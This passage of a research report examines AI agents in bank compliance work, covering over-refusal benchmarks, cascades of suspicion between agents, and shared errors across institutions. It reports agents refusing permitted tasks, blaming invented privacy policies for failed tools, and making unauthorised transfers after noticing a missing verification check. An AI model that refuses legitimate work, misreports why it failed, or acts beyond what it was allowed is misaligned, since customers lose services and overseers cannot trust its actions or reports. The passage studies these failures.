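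|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 13% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 33% | 58% |

The models that refused more permitted tasks also carried out more prohibited ones. The correlation between the two columns is 0.94, and Mistral Large 3 was worst on both. If the models differed only in how cautious they were, the correlation would be negative. The positive correlation suggests that the weaker models refuse legitimate requests mainly because they can't tell them from prohibited ones. Telling such a model to be less cautious would make it refuse fewer legitimate requests but carry out more prohibited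 ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the main exception. It carried out about as few prohibited tasks as GPT-5.6 Luna but refused permitted ones almost twice as often. That looks like excess caution, and a more permissive instruction might reduce it.

The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful. Llama 3.3 70B is reported to have completed 97% of permitted tasks and refused 10%, but each conversation can have only one outcome, so the two figures shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Asif and colleagues also report results for "safe twins", which are permitted tasks that closely resemble prohibited ones. In one pair, the prohibited task is to send a finance analyst's confidential report to an outsider without approval, and the safe twin is to send it to an authorised colleague. For each of the 13 models, the over-refusal rate on the twins is exactly one percentage point lower than the general rate. Separate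 measurements would hardly ever differ by the same amount for every model, so the twins are probably not an independent check. An error of a point or two wouldn't change the broad pattern, but it might change the ranking of models with similar scores.

### Refusals with invented reasons

An agent may also refuse because a tool has failed. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave models tools that appeared to work but returned nothing usable, such as an empty record. An honest agent would report that the lookup had failed. Singh counted how often the models instead blamed a privacy or security policy, although no policy restricted the records.

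With neutral instructions, the models invented refusals in 1 of 396 usable runs (0.25%). Singh then added two sentences telling the models to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted information. The invented refusals rose to 15 of 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 involved medical records, and the rest involved contracts, personnel files and user profiles. None involved the financial tools, which looked up account balances, transactions and orders.

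The models tested were old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3), so the rates may not apply to current agents. The absence of refusals on financial tools is weak reassurance, because only a minority of the 30 test questions concerned those tools and a refusal rate of 1% could easily have gone unnoticed. Identity checks also rely on personal profiles, which did produce invented refusals. A bank's instructions to a compliance agent are likely to contain much more cautionary language than Singh's two sentences.

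Much more often, the models mistook the empty reply for a real finding. With neutral instructions they did this in 56.6% of runs, for instance by reporting that a user had no profile. For a compliance agent, the consequences would depend on which tool had failed. The agent might clear a sanctioned person after an empty reply from a sanctions database, or conclude that a real charity doesn't exist after an empty reply from the register of charities.

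### Agents that act when they should stop

Evidence that agents enforce too little is at least as strong as evidence that they enforce too much. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. The other version contains a single reason to stop, such as contradictory instructions, conflicting records or a broken verification tool, and the agent should refuse or ask a question.

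On average, the models handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly and 59.1% of the second. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves of a pair right 59.5% of the time. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero on that measure.

When the reason to stop emerged only during the work, the agent had seen it and carried on in 74% of the failed cases. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

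Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should stop (79.0%) than when it should act (76.5%). Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was also unusually restrained in *BLINDSPOT*. These two separate tests suggest that caution varies by developer, and that a bank's choice of model could affect how many customers it turns away. However, some of the failures to act were not refusals, because the models tried the task and couldn't complete it.

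These results suggest that a compliance agent will be too lenient if its job is to release payments or open accounts, since it will let people through despite a missing check. But a bank may instead have an agent work through a queue of alerts with a tool that freezes accounts. Freezing an account then completes the task, and holding back means stopping to ask a question. The tendency to press on that Liu and colleagues found could make such an agent freeze accounts on weak evidence. This remains a prediction, because their tasks did not include an instruction to block a customer who was innocent. It would be simple to test by giving the same agent the same alerts and changing only which action it has to take.

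## Does caution grow as a case passes from one agent to the next?

Each extra check that can stop a legitimate case makes it more likely to fail, even if no agent knows what the others decided. In experiments, later agents also often copy earlier judgments. But they copy lenient judgments as well as harsh ones, so this copying does not always make the outcome more cautious.

### How separate checks add up

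Suppose a case must pass n checks, any of which can refuse it, and each check wrongly refuses a share f of legitimate cases. If the checks err independently, a legitimate case passes all of them with probability (1 − f)^n. The share that fails somewhere is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If six checks each independently refuse 3% of valid cases, together they refuse 1 − 0.97^6, or 16.7%, of valid cases. The owner of each check can still truthfully report an error rate of only 3%.

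The total depends heavily on whether the checks make their mistakes on the same people.

| Errors of six checks that each wrongly refuse 3% | Legitimate cases refused by at least one |
|---|---|
| All six refuse the same people | 3% |
| All six refuse the same 1.5%, and each refuses another 1.5% independently | 10% |
| All errors are independent | 16.7% |
| No two checks refuse the same person | 18% |

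In real chains, the agents' errors probably overlap in part. Two programs that check the British charity's trustee against the same sanctions list will often both flag him, while a transaction monitor reacts to something else. When errors overlap, fewer people lose access, but those who do may also be turned away by the next bank they try.

An alert counts in the formula only if it leads to a refusal. If a reviewer at each step releases nine out of ten wrongly flagged cases, f drops from 3% to 0.3% and the total over six checks drops to 1.8%.

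Extra checks also catch more crime, but each adds less than the one before. Suppose 1,000 cases in a million are prohibited, and each check independently catches 70% of prohibited cases. The first check stops 700 prohibited cases and about 30,000 legitimate ones. The first five catch nearly all the prohibited cases, so the sixth stops fewer than two more, but it still stops about 25,700 more legitimate ones.

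Researchers can detect a cascade by giving the later agent the same case with and without the earlier agent's output. They also need to repeat the run on identical input, because language models sometimes change their answers by chance. When Chaughule and colleagues added high-risk tags to the input of a published tool that grades cryptocurrency addresses, the grade changed for 21 of 40 addresses. Running the tool again on identical input also changed 21 of 40, so the tags had no visible effect beyond chance.

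### One piece of evidence, counted three times

An agent can raise a later agent's suspicion without adding any new information. Suppose a customer has a 0.1% chance of being prohibited, and the first agent finds a name match that is 20 times as likely for a prohibited customer as for a legitimate one. The match multiplies the odds that the customer is prohibited rather than legitimate by 20. A second agent receives the first agent's estimate, finds the same match, counts it as new evidence, and multiplies the odds by 20 again. A third agent does the same.

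| Stage | Odds of being prohibited | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the name match | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| First agent counts the match | 20 to 999 | 2.0% |
| Second agent counts it again | 400 to 999 | 28.6% |
| Third agent counts it again | 8,000 to 999 | 88.9% |

The correct figure is 2% throughout, because no agent has learned anything new since the first one saw the match. A chain that refuses anyone above 10% would serve this customer after the first count and refuse them after the second. The agents reach 89% because they have lost track of where the evidence came from and count the same match three times. Their arithmetic is sound, and 89% would be correct if they had found three separate pieces of evidence, each as strong as the match.

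In the charity's case, the correspondent bank's agent might receive a screening alert, an investigator's note about a "possible sanctions link" and a raised risk rating. All three could come from the trustee's name, even though they look like separate warnings.

Language models do not calculate odds in this way, so the table only illustrates how much repetition could matter. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how false beliefs spread between agents: agents treat one another's output as a premise, repetition makes a claim seem better supported, and systems store and reuse unverified claims. It recommends recording the source of each claim, which would let the third agent see that it had only one piece of evidence.

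Double counting can also make agents too lenient. Three agents that each give full weight to the same forged passport could clear a launderer. Whether double counting leads to more refusals depends partly on what the agents write down. If a bank records each alert in detail but each clean check only briefly, agents are more likely to repeat the suspicious evidence.

### What the theory of information cascades predicts

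*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a well-known economic model of how people come to copy one another. In it, people decide in turn, each with a private clue about the right choice. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not the clues behind those choices.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) works through a standard version with two options. Each agent follows its own clue as long as the numbers of earlier choices for the two options differ by at most one. Once one option is ahead by two, the next agent picks it regardless of its own clue. That choice reveals nothing about the agent's clue, so every later agent is in the same position and copies too.

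Suppose that a customer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that each agent's clue is right 70% of the time. We can take the agents in pairs. Both members of a pair are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%

A cascade of 21 agents does better than one agent alone, which is wrong 30% of the time. But it does far worse than 21 agents who decide separately and take a majority vote, who would be wrong only 2.6% of the time, because most of the evidence the agents in a cascade see has no effect on the outcome.

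The most important difference between a chain of compliance agents and this model is that a refusal in the chain often ends the case. If each agent in a bank can veto a customer, the fourth agent sees only customers whom the first three have approved. Later agents can therefore copy approvals, or warnings attached to open cases, but not refusals. Herding could therefore make the last agents in a veto chain too lenient. A refusal can influence other agents only if it leaves a record that they read, for example when the customer applies elsewhere.

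Agents in the model also know that the tenth refusal in a row is copied and adds no information, so they grow no more confident as the line gets longer. A language model might instead count ten refusals as ten independent opinions, which is the double-counting error again.

Two other differences work in opposite directions. Compliance agents usually pass on their evidence and reasons, so a later agent can check them and stop the cascade. But agents built on the same model and reading the same file don't have independent evidence, so a majority vote among them could be little better than one agent's opinion.

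### Do AI agents follow the agents before them?

The test that most resembles a chain of human reviewers uses loan applications. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 5,760 synthetic applications in four roles: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In the chain arrangement, each agent saw the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last agent made the binding decision. In the panel arrangement, the four agents decided separately and an AI judge combined their answers. The same model played every role within a run.

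The order of the roles changed the approval rate, which ranged from 71.5% to 93.2% across the 24 possible orders with Llama 3.1 70B. Rates were lowest when the risk manager came first and highest when the data scientist did. The applications, instructions and model stayed the same, so a range this wide must come from the roles' influence on one another.

On average, however, the chain was not more cautious than the panel.

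| Model | Chain, lowest to highest approval | Chain, average | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4% to 95.4% | 81.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.5% to 93.2% | 83.1% | 81.7% |

With the larger model, the chain approved slightly more applicants than the panel. With the smaller model, the chain was much stricter than the panel, but that panel is a poor benchmark because its judge approved almost everyone, including 95% of applicants with low credit scores. Which role goes first matters more to an applicant than whether the roles work in a chain.

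One finding does suggest that caution grows. Bajaj and colleagues noticed that when an earlier role used a hedge such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", a later risk manager often treated it as a sign of hidden risk. Hedged wording raised denials by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data, which would take a denial rate of 17% to about 21%. This is a brief observation within a larger study, but it describes a plausible way for suspicion to build up. The first agent judges a customer acceptable but adds a reservation to be safe, and the next agent gives the reservation more weight than the judgment.

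The study has two important limits. It measures approvals and denials but doesn't identify which denials were wrong, so a stricter order of roles might have been better at rejecting bad loans. Also, the last role could overrule everyone before it, which an agent in a veto chain can't do.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested copying on a much larger scale, with 168,480 agents and 13 models, although they did not study refusals. Agents chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. Only some groups could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

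Seeing the counts shifted every model away from what it recommended independently. For all 13 models, when the songs were listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than the song's own appeal did. On average, the shift away from independent judgment was about four times as large as in a well-known experiment with people, and about nine times as large when the agents saw counts but the songs were in random order. This comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them.

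A compliance agent has less reason to copy others than the agents in this test did. Nobody can check whether a song deserves a recommendation, and these agents had to ignore 44 of the 48 songs, so the counts also determined what they read. An agent that reviews an alert has a particular customer to assess and usually some facts to compare.

The two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether more capable models copy less. Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were ranked. Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models copy more. In their tests, roles played by large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an error, while those played by the 3B model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors.

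Agreement is weak evidence of copying, though, because four copies of a competent model that read the same file should mostly agree even without copying. The effect of order is better evidence, and it was much smaller in the 70B model (a range of 22 percentage points) than in the 3B model (59 points). Hashemi and colleagues also tested far more models, including newer ones. Their conclusion is more convincing, at least for tasks where the agent can judge the material for itself.

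### A judge that copied the risk score

The Bitcoin pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues audited provides the most direct evidence about money-laundering checks. In that pipeline, both the judge and the agent that gathers its evidence see a detector's risk score before the judge gives a verdict. A gate that tests the judge's legal citations can then cancel a flag. A fixed rule applies to wallets with a score of 0.90 or more.

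The researchers replaced the detector's score with an invented one and left everything else identical, to test whether the judge used the evidence or just the score. The clearest test used 28 written cases based on 14 patterns of money laundering. Each case that broke the rules had a near-identical twin that did not. They showed the judge a score of 0.10 for the violations and 0.90 for the lawful cases, so that the score always contradicted the facts.

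| Model acting as judge | Followed the wrong score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the pipeline's usual model | 96% of calls |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% |

Errors do pass from one component to the next here, but they are not specifically errors of caution. The 8B judge cleared violations with low scores as readily as it flagged lawful cases with high scores.

Part of the effect comes from the pipeline's instructions, which required the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score. The researchers also tested instructions that described the score as an uncertain estimate. With the original instructions, the 8B model flagged a case 96 percentage points more often when the score was 0.90 than when it was 0.10. The new instructions cut that difference to 48 points, and for the larger Llama and Qwen models it fell to between 5 and 10. A bank that tells its agent to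 follow risk tiers is in effect telling it to copy the score, and using a better model will not fully correct that.

The judge could interpret much less of the real Bitcoin data, because each transaction's features are unlabelled numbers. With the pipeline's usual instructions, all four models tested followed the detector's score every time. Following the score is defensible when the detector is fairly good and the judge can't interpret anything else. But the judge then adds no independent check, and a reader of its written reasons would wrongly think that two components had examined the transaction.

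The judge's copying had little effect on the final result. To calculate the wallet rule's 94% share of the credit, Chaughule and colleagues tested every combination of components on 120 transactions, only eight of them illicit. The average chance of a flag was 58.7%. The wallet rule added 55.4 percentage points, the judge added 11.9, and the gate subtracted 8.7. Changing the score shown to the 8B judge moved it from flagging nothing to flagging everything, but the final flag rate moved by only 3.7 points because the gate cancelled nearly all of the judge's flags.

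So a later check can stop a cascade, but this one did so for a poor reason. The gate compares the verdict with the legal clauses and has no information about what the customer did. In another test, with the score hidden, the judge flagged all 74 transactions in a new sample, of which 26 were illicit. The gate cancelled 70 of the flags, including at least 22 correct ones. Rejecting nearly every flag removes false ones, but it doesn't help the chain tell illicit transactions from legitimate ones.

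The wallet rule was not much better. The pipeline flagged 37 of 80 lawful transactions that the wallet model had not seen in training, and 36 of those flags came from the rule. Most of the wrongful flags in this pipeline therefore did not come from agents influencing one another.

### Why hiding the score did not help

Withholding the score from the judge keeps it from copying the score, but when Chaughule and colleagues did this, the 8B Llama judge flagged every transaction, lawful or not.

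The Qwen judge flagged 72% of the lawful transactions that the detector had scored as high-risk, but only 37% of those scored as low-risk, even though it could no longer see the scores. The evidence still reflected the scores, because the investigating agent had seen them and searched differently depending on what they were. The number of wallets the agent looked up, the number of tool errors, and whether it used up its allowed steps were often enough to tell a high-scored case from a low-scored one. Given one of each, a simple classifier would pick out the high-scored case about 80% of the time.

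Similarly, if a screening agent marks the charity's payment as high-risk, an investigating agent may search three times as long and find more coincidences that look odd. Deleting the words "high-risk" before the next agent reads the file would not remove those extra coincidences. The next agent could judge the case independently only if its evidence came from an agent that had not seen the mark.

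Hiding the score also sent more lawful cases to human reviewers, because the redesigned pipeline referred disagreements to a person. The share of lawful transactions that a person had to review rose from 57% to 73% with Qwen as judge, and from 50% to 100% with Llama.

These tests used old models as judges, and the audit covered only one pipeline in depth. Current models would probably rely more on readable facts, as the larger Llama did. But the leak through the evidence came from how the pipeline divided the work, so a better judge alone would not remove it.

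### A history of refusals

An agent may also become more cautious because of its own past decisions. This could matter to a bank that has one agent work through a long queue of alerts in a single conversation, where the agent can still see each earlier decision.

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested this in an appendix to *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*. They filled the start of a conversation with harmful requests, such as moving money to a suspicious account, each followed by a short refusal. They then gave the agent ordinary tasks that it should have accepted and counted how often it refused.

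| Model | No earlier refusals | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

This is the clearest evidence that refusals can lead to wrongful refusals. The earlier refusals were all correct and unrelated to the later tasks, yet they raised the 8B Llama model's rate of wrongful refusals from zero to about one in seven. Most of the increase came within the first five correct refusals.

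The effect varies widely between models, and model size does not explain the variation. The larger Qwen3 model showed little effect, but the 70B Llama model showed almost as strong an effect as the 8B one. The cause is more likely to be differences in how each developer trained its models.

The researchers wrote the refusals themselves, all in response to harmful requests, and the agents saw nothing else before the ordinary tasks. In a real queue of alerts, most customers would be legitimate, so an accurate agent would clear most of them and have few refusals in its history. But an overcautious agent would add a refusal to the conversation each time it wrongly turned a customer away, which could make the next refusal more likely. Nobody has tested this effect, since the experiment didn't use refusals that the agent had made by mistake.

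After completing 20 routine tasks, agents handled harmful requests safely 9 to 52 percentage points more often than at the start of a conversation. Their average performance on two standard tests of tool use hardly changed, so agents can get better at refusing harmful requests without getting worse at legitimate ones. The effect of an agent's recent history seems to depend on whether it consists of work or refusals.

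### When a search tool refuses

A compliance agent also depends on tools that can themselves refuse. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, studied how agents react when a search tool reports that it found nothing reliable. They removed the relevant passages from a large collection of Wikipedia text so that the agent could not find its answers there. An ordinary search tool would still have returned irrelevant passages, but the modified tool returned a one-sentence refusal.

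Declining to answer was the correct response, because the agent no longer had any evidence. Two Qwen3 models declined 23% of the time when they received irrelevant passages and 97% of the time after the tool refused. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 28% to 57%. Two newer and stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, usually answered from memory despite the refusal. Their average rate of declining rose from 1.4% to 3.2%.

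This result can't count as over-refusal, but it shows how readily one component's refusal can stop the next. In one version of the same study, a language model judged whether the search results were good enough, and the tool refused if none were. On one set of questions, with Qwen3 32B as the agent, the tool wrongly refused at least once in 34% of the runs in which the answer was available, and the share of questions the agent answered correctly dropped from 32% to 24%. With Haiku, wrongful refusals occurred in 52% of such runs, and correct answers dropped from 54% to 45%. Some of the loss may be due to the judge removing useful passages.

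The losses were smaller than the number of wrongful refusals, partly because the later agent can search again or may already know the answer, which weakens the cascade. On a second set of questions, Haiku lost less than one percentage point even though the tool wrongly refused in 31% of runs.

The wording of the refusal also affected how often Haiku declined. Its rate rose from 57% to 81% when the tool suggested trying a different search or answering "unknown". A mild warning attached to the ordinary search results had almost no effect on Haiku. The newer Claude models responded more to their owner's instructions than to the tool. An instruction not to guess without evidence raised their rate of declining to 17%.

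This doesn't show that newer models would resist a wrongful refusal in compliance work. They ignored the tool because they were confident in their own answers, and no model's training covers whether a small charity's trustee is on today's sanctions list.

### From copying to caution

These experiments show that one component's output can change the next one's decision, but none of them tracked legitimate customers through a chain of compliance agents and counted the refusals at each step. The claim that suspicion grows with every handover still rests on calculations like the one that turned 2% into 89%. In the nearest real-world case, the chain from correspondent banks to exporters, the loss of access spread, but suspicion did not necessarily spread with it. No published test has examined how one bank's agent responds to a warning from another bank's agent.

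*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) has a design that could easily be adapted to test whether agents double count earlier warnings. It gives a model one private fact with a stated reliability, such as a symptom that points to appendicitis in 66.7% of cases, then shows it the decisions of one to three advisers and asks for its own. A researcher could replace the symptom with a customer's documents and the advisers with earlier compliance agents. In half the cases, the researcher would tell the later agent that all the warnings came from a single name match. If the agent refused these customers as often as it refused those with independent warnings, it would be counting the same evidence more than once.

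Testing each agent separately might be enough to predict how a long chain would behave. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that researchers could forecast how far a post would spread through a network of AI agents by measuring how one agent responded to its contacts' actions. The measurement worked only if it recreated the agent's situation. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but it did so far more often when 20 of 100 had. If compliance agents also respond more to the number of warnings than to the proportion, a customer with 20 false alerts in 100 checks could be worse off than one with 2 in 10. A long record would then pose the greatest risk to customers with common names, who set off the most false alerts.

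## Can a person refused by one institution still go to another?

A wrongful refusal does much less harm if another bank accepts the customer, which is less likely if banks tend to wrongly refuse the same people.

Suppose four banks each wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four refuse the same person is 0.03^4, which is less than one in a million. If they always refuse the same people, the chance is 3%. The table shows the expected results for a million legitimate applicants who each apply to all four banks.

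| Errors of the four banks | At least one bank refuses | All four refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 115,000 | 1 |
| Half shared, half independent | 74,000 | 15,000 |
| Fully shared | 30,000 | 30,000 |

A payment in a chain of checks has to pass every one, so fewer payments fail when the checks share errors. But a person choosing a bank needs only one to accept them, so shared errors leave some people refused by every bank. If half of the errors are shared, the number of people in this position rises from about one to 15,000.

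The British charity can move to a new bank, but if that bank uses the same correspondent bank to send dollars, the payment will go through the same check.

Independent errors also help criminals. If each bank catches 95% of launderers, a launderer who tries one bank has a 5% chance of being accepted, and one who tries four has an 18.5% chance of being accepted by at least one. Banks share information about customers largely to prevent this.

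### When everyone uses the same model

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many institutions make decisions with the same or very similar algorithms. Most research on it concerns hiring.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that can both use the same algorithm. They showed that sharing it can make the firms' decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate case by case, because a good candidate it underrates gets no second assessment. They also stressed that monoculture is not always harmful.

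The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision by one firm is not usually a special moral concern, but that it becomes one when the same algorithm, or several built on the same data, shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), they object to this even if the excluded people do not share a race, sex or similar trait. In later work, Creel adds that the excluded can reasonably reject a system if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion, not just move it to other people. By that test, a customer whom every bank refuses over a name match has a strong complaint, because comparing dates of birth costs the banks little.

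Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed measuring the problem by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share who would fail everywhere if the decisions were independent. For the four banks with fully shared errors, this ratio is about 37,000. If all four instead refused the same 20% of applicants, it would be only 125, although far more people would be shut out. The ratio is designed to measure overlap separately from accuracy, so it should be reported with the share of people who fail everywhere.

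### One supplier, 156 employers

The best real-world data come from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of 4.2 million job applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the supplier pymetrics, which has applicants play online games and scores them with models trained on how current employees play. Pymetrics had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers counted these as rejections, since employers with thousands of applicants are unlikely to look at applications that weren't recommended.

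Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, about 3% would have got none at the average rejection rate. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected from independent decisions. These comparisons are rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but the researchers accounted for that in their own calculation and also found that significantly more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce.

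The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people don't apply everywhere. When the researchers limited each person to positions that shared applicants with those they had actually applied to, it took 25 applications, more than most people could make to banks, to bring the share of people rejected everywhere they applied below 0.1%. With independent decisions, it would have taken 10.

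The shared supplier may not have caused all of this. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, where the rate of rejection by every employer was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. But those applications were designed to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, and a weak one may be rejected everywhere even if every employer judges independently. The pymetrics models also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so some of the overlap came from shared evidence. Refusals by banks that ask for the same documents and check the same lists would overlap for the same reason.

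### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying models from different developers gives banks only limited protection against a monoculture, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Wrong answers overlapped more among models from the same company, but also among accurate models from different companies.

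Using a measure that corrects for accuracy, Goel, Struber and colleagues also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer test on legal rules, found an even larger overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

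*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction and the human figure comes from separate research.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how the overlap would affect applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% would get none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, since every firm would interview the same people.

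Some of that 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the figure isn't a rate of wrongful exclusion. Using different models also lowered it from 75% to 20%, which gave many more people a chance, though far fewer than independent decisions would have.

The Colombian test is also somewhat encouraging. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, while the best single model was right on only 90.5%. Someone who could put their case to every model would nearly always find one that got it right, though sometimes by luck. A bank that combined the models by majority vote would not get the same benefit, because a vote of 15 models was right only 84.3% of the time.

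None of these tests used compliance cases, and a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. Researchers would have to give the same legitimate applicants to different banks' agents to find out how many of them every bank would refuse.

### The mosque in the terrorism database

Institutions that consult the same records can also exclude the same person without any AI. In 2014 HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London. A trustee told the BBC that the bank's letter described the mosque as outside its "risk appetite", according to The Independent's *HSBC closes bank accounts belonging to Muslim clients in the UK*. HSBC denied that religion played a part.

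In June 2015, the BBC called the mosque and said it had a profile in World-Check, a database that Thomson Reuters sold to banks for checking customers. The profile put the mosque in the category "Terrorism". The mosque was not a subscriber and had not known about the profile before the call. It sued for libel in March 2016.

Both sides accepted much of what followed in a statement that their lawyers read in court, which the media-law blog Inforrm published as *Statement in Open Court* (2017). The profile had put the mosque in the wrong category. It relied on press reports and allegations that were many years old and predated the mosque's reorganisation and the creation of the charity that now runs it. Subscribers had read the profile. After it was published, the mosque's bank closed its account, and several other banks refused to take the mosque on. Thomson Reuters withdrew the allegation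 and paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation* (2017).

Nobody has established that the profile caused the refusals. The statement records this only as the mosque's inference, and HSBC would not discuss the closures with the journalist who investigated them (Oborne, in *Why did HSBC shut down bank accounts?*). The inference is reasonable because several banks refused the mosque and many banks used the database. But the radical preacher Abu Hamza had once been an imam there, and the press had covered him heavily. A bank could have found the old stories itself and drawn the same wrong conclusion about the mosque.

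World-Check drew largely on open sources, including Wikipedia, according to Middle East Eye's *London mosque case exposes pitfalls of 'terror list' database*. AI agents that search the web for bad news about customers, like the one Chernakov and colleagues built, would read many of the same pages. If each bank's agent found the same outdated article and missed its date, the banks could all refuse the mosque even if they shared no database or model.

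The number of other people who had the same experience is unknown. IBTimes UK (2017) reported that after the settlement, 25 to 30 people told the mosque's lawyers they believed they were in the database too. They only suspected this, and some of those who were listed may have had accurate profiles.

### A fraud marker that follows the customer

Institutions share warnings more directly through Britain's National Fraud Database. It is run by Cifas, a body with more than 775 members, including banks, lenders, insurers and phone companies (Cifas, 2026). A member that believes it has found fraud files a case on a person, often called a marker, and the other members see it when that person applies to them. Cifas says 90% of members check new customers against the database and that members made over 49 million searches in 2023. Members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year,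 according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026).

A marker doesn't oblige members to refuse someone, and some are more lenient than others or will offer a basic account. Lipson's *Locked out*, written for the consumer organisation Which?, found that many refuse in practice. A marker can last six years, and the firm that files it need not tell the customer, who may learn of it only after several rejections. Those rejected applications can damage the person's credit score, so applying to more banks can make acceptance less likely.

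The database can also affect a person's existing accounts. Some members use a monitoring service that alerts them immediately when another member files something connected to one of their customers. This is a cascade between institutions, because one bank's judgment directly changes what the next bank knows.

Members need clear, relevant and rigorous evidence before they file a marker, but they don't always have it. In one case, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, accepted that a bank could close a woman's account but ordered it to remove her marker because the bank had not shown that she knew about the fraud. In another case, *DRN 5604318*, the Service ordered HSBC to remove a marker that had made it hard for a man to keep even a basic account, and to pay him £150.

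The ombudsman received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas in 2022–23 and was upholding about 31% of such complaints, which would be roughly 360 upheld in a year. Cifas responded that successful complaints were very few compared with the 409,000 cases its members recorded in 2022. On those figures, they come to less than 0.1% of cases.

The error rate probably lies between the two percentages. The 31% is probably far too high, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. The 0.1% is probably too low, because people who don't know about a marker can't challenge it, and those who do must first complain to the firm that filed it. The 409,000 also includes identity fraud, the largest category, whereas the disputes Lipson describes are mostly about people whom a bank accused of misusing their own accounts. There were about 375,000 markers for misuse at the time. If 1%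 of them were wrong, about 3,750 people would have had a false marker.

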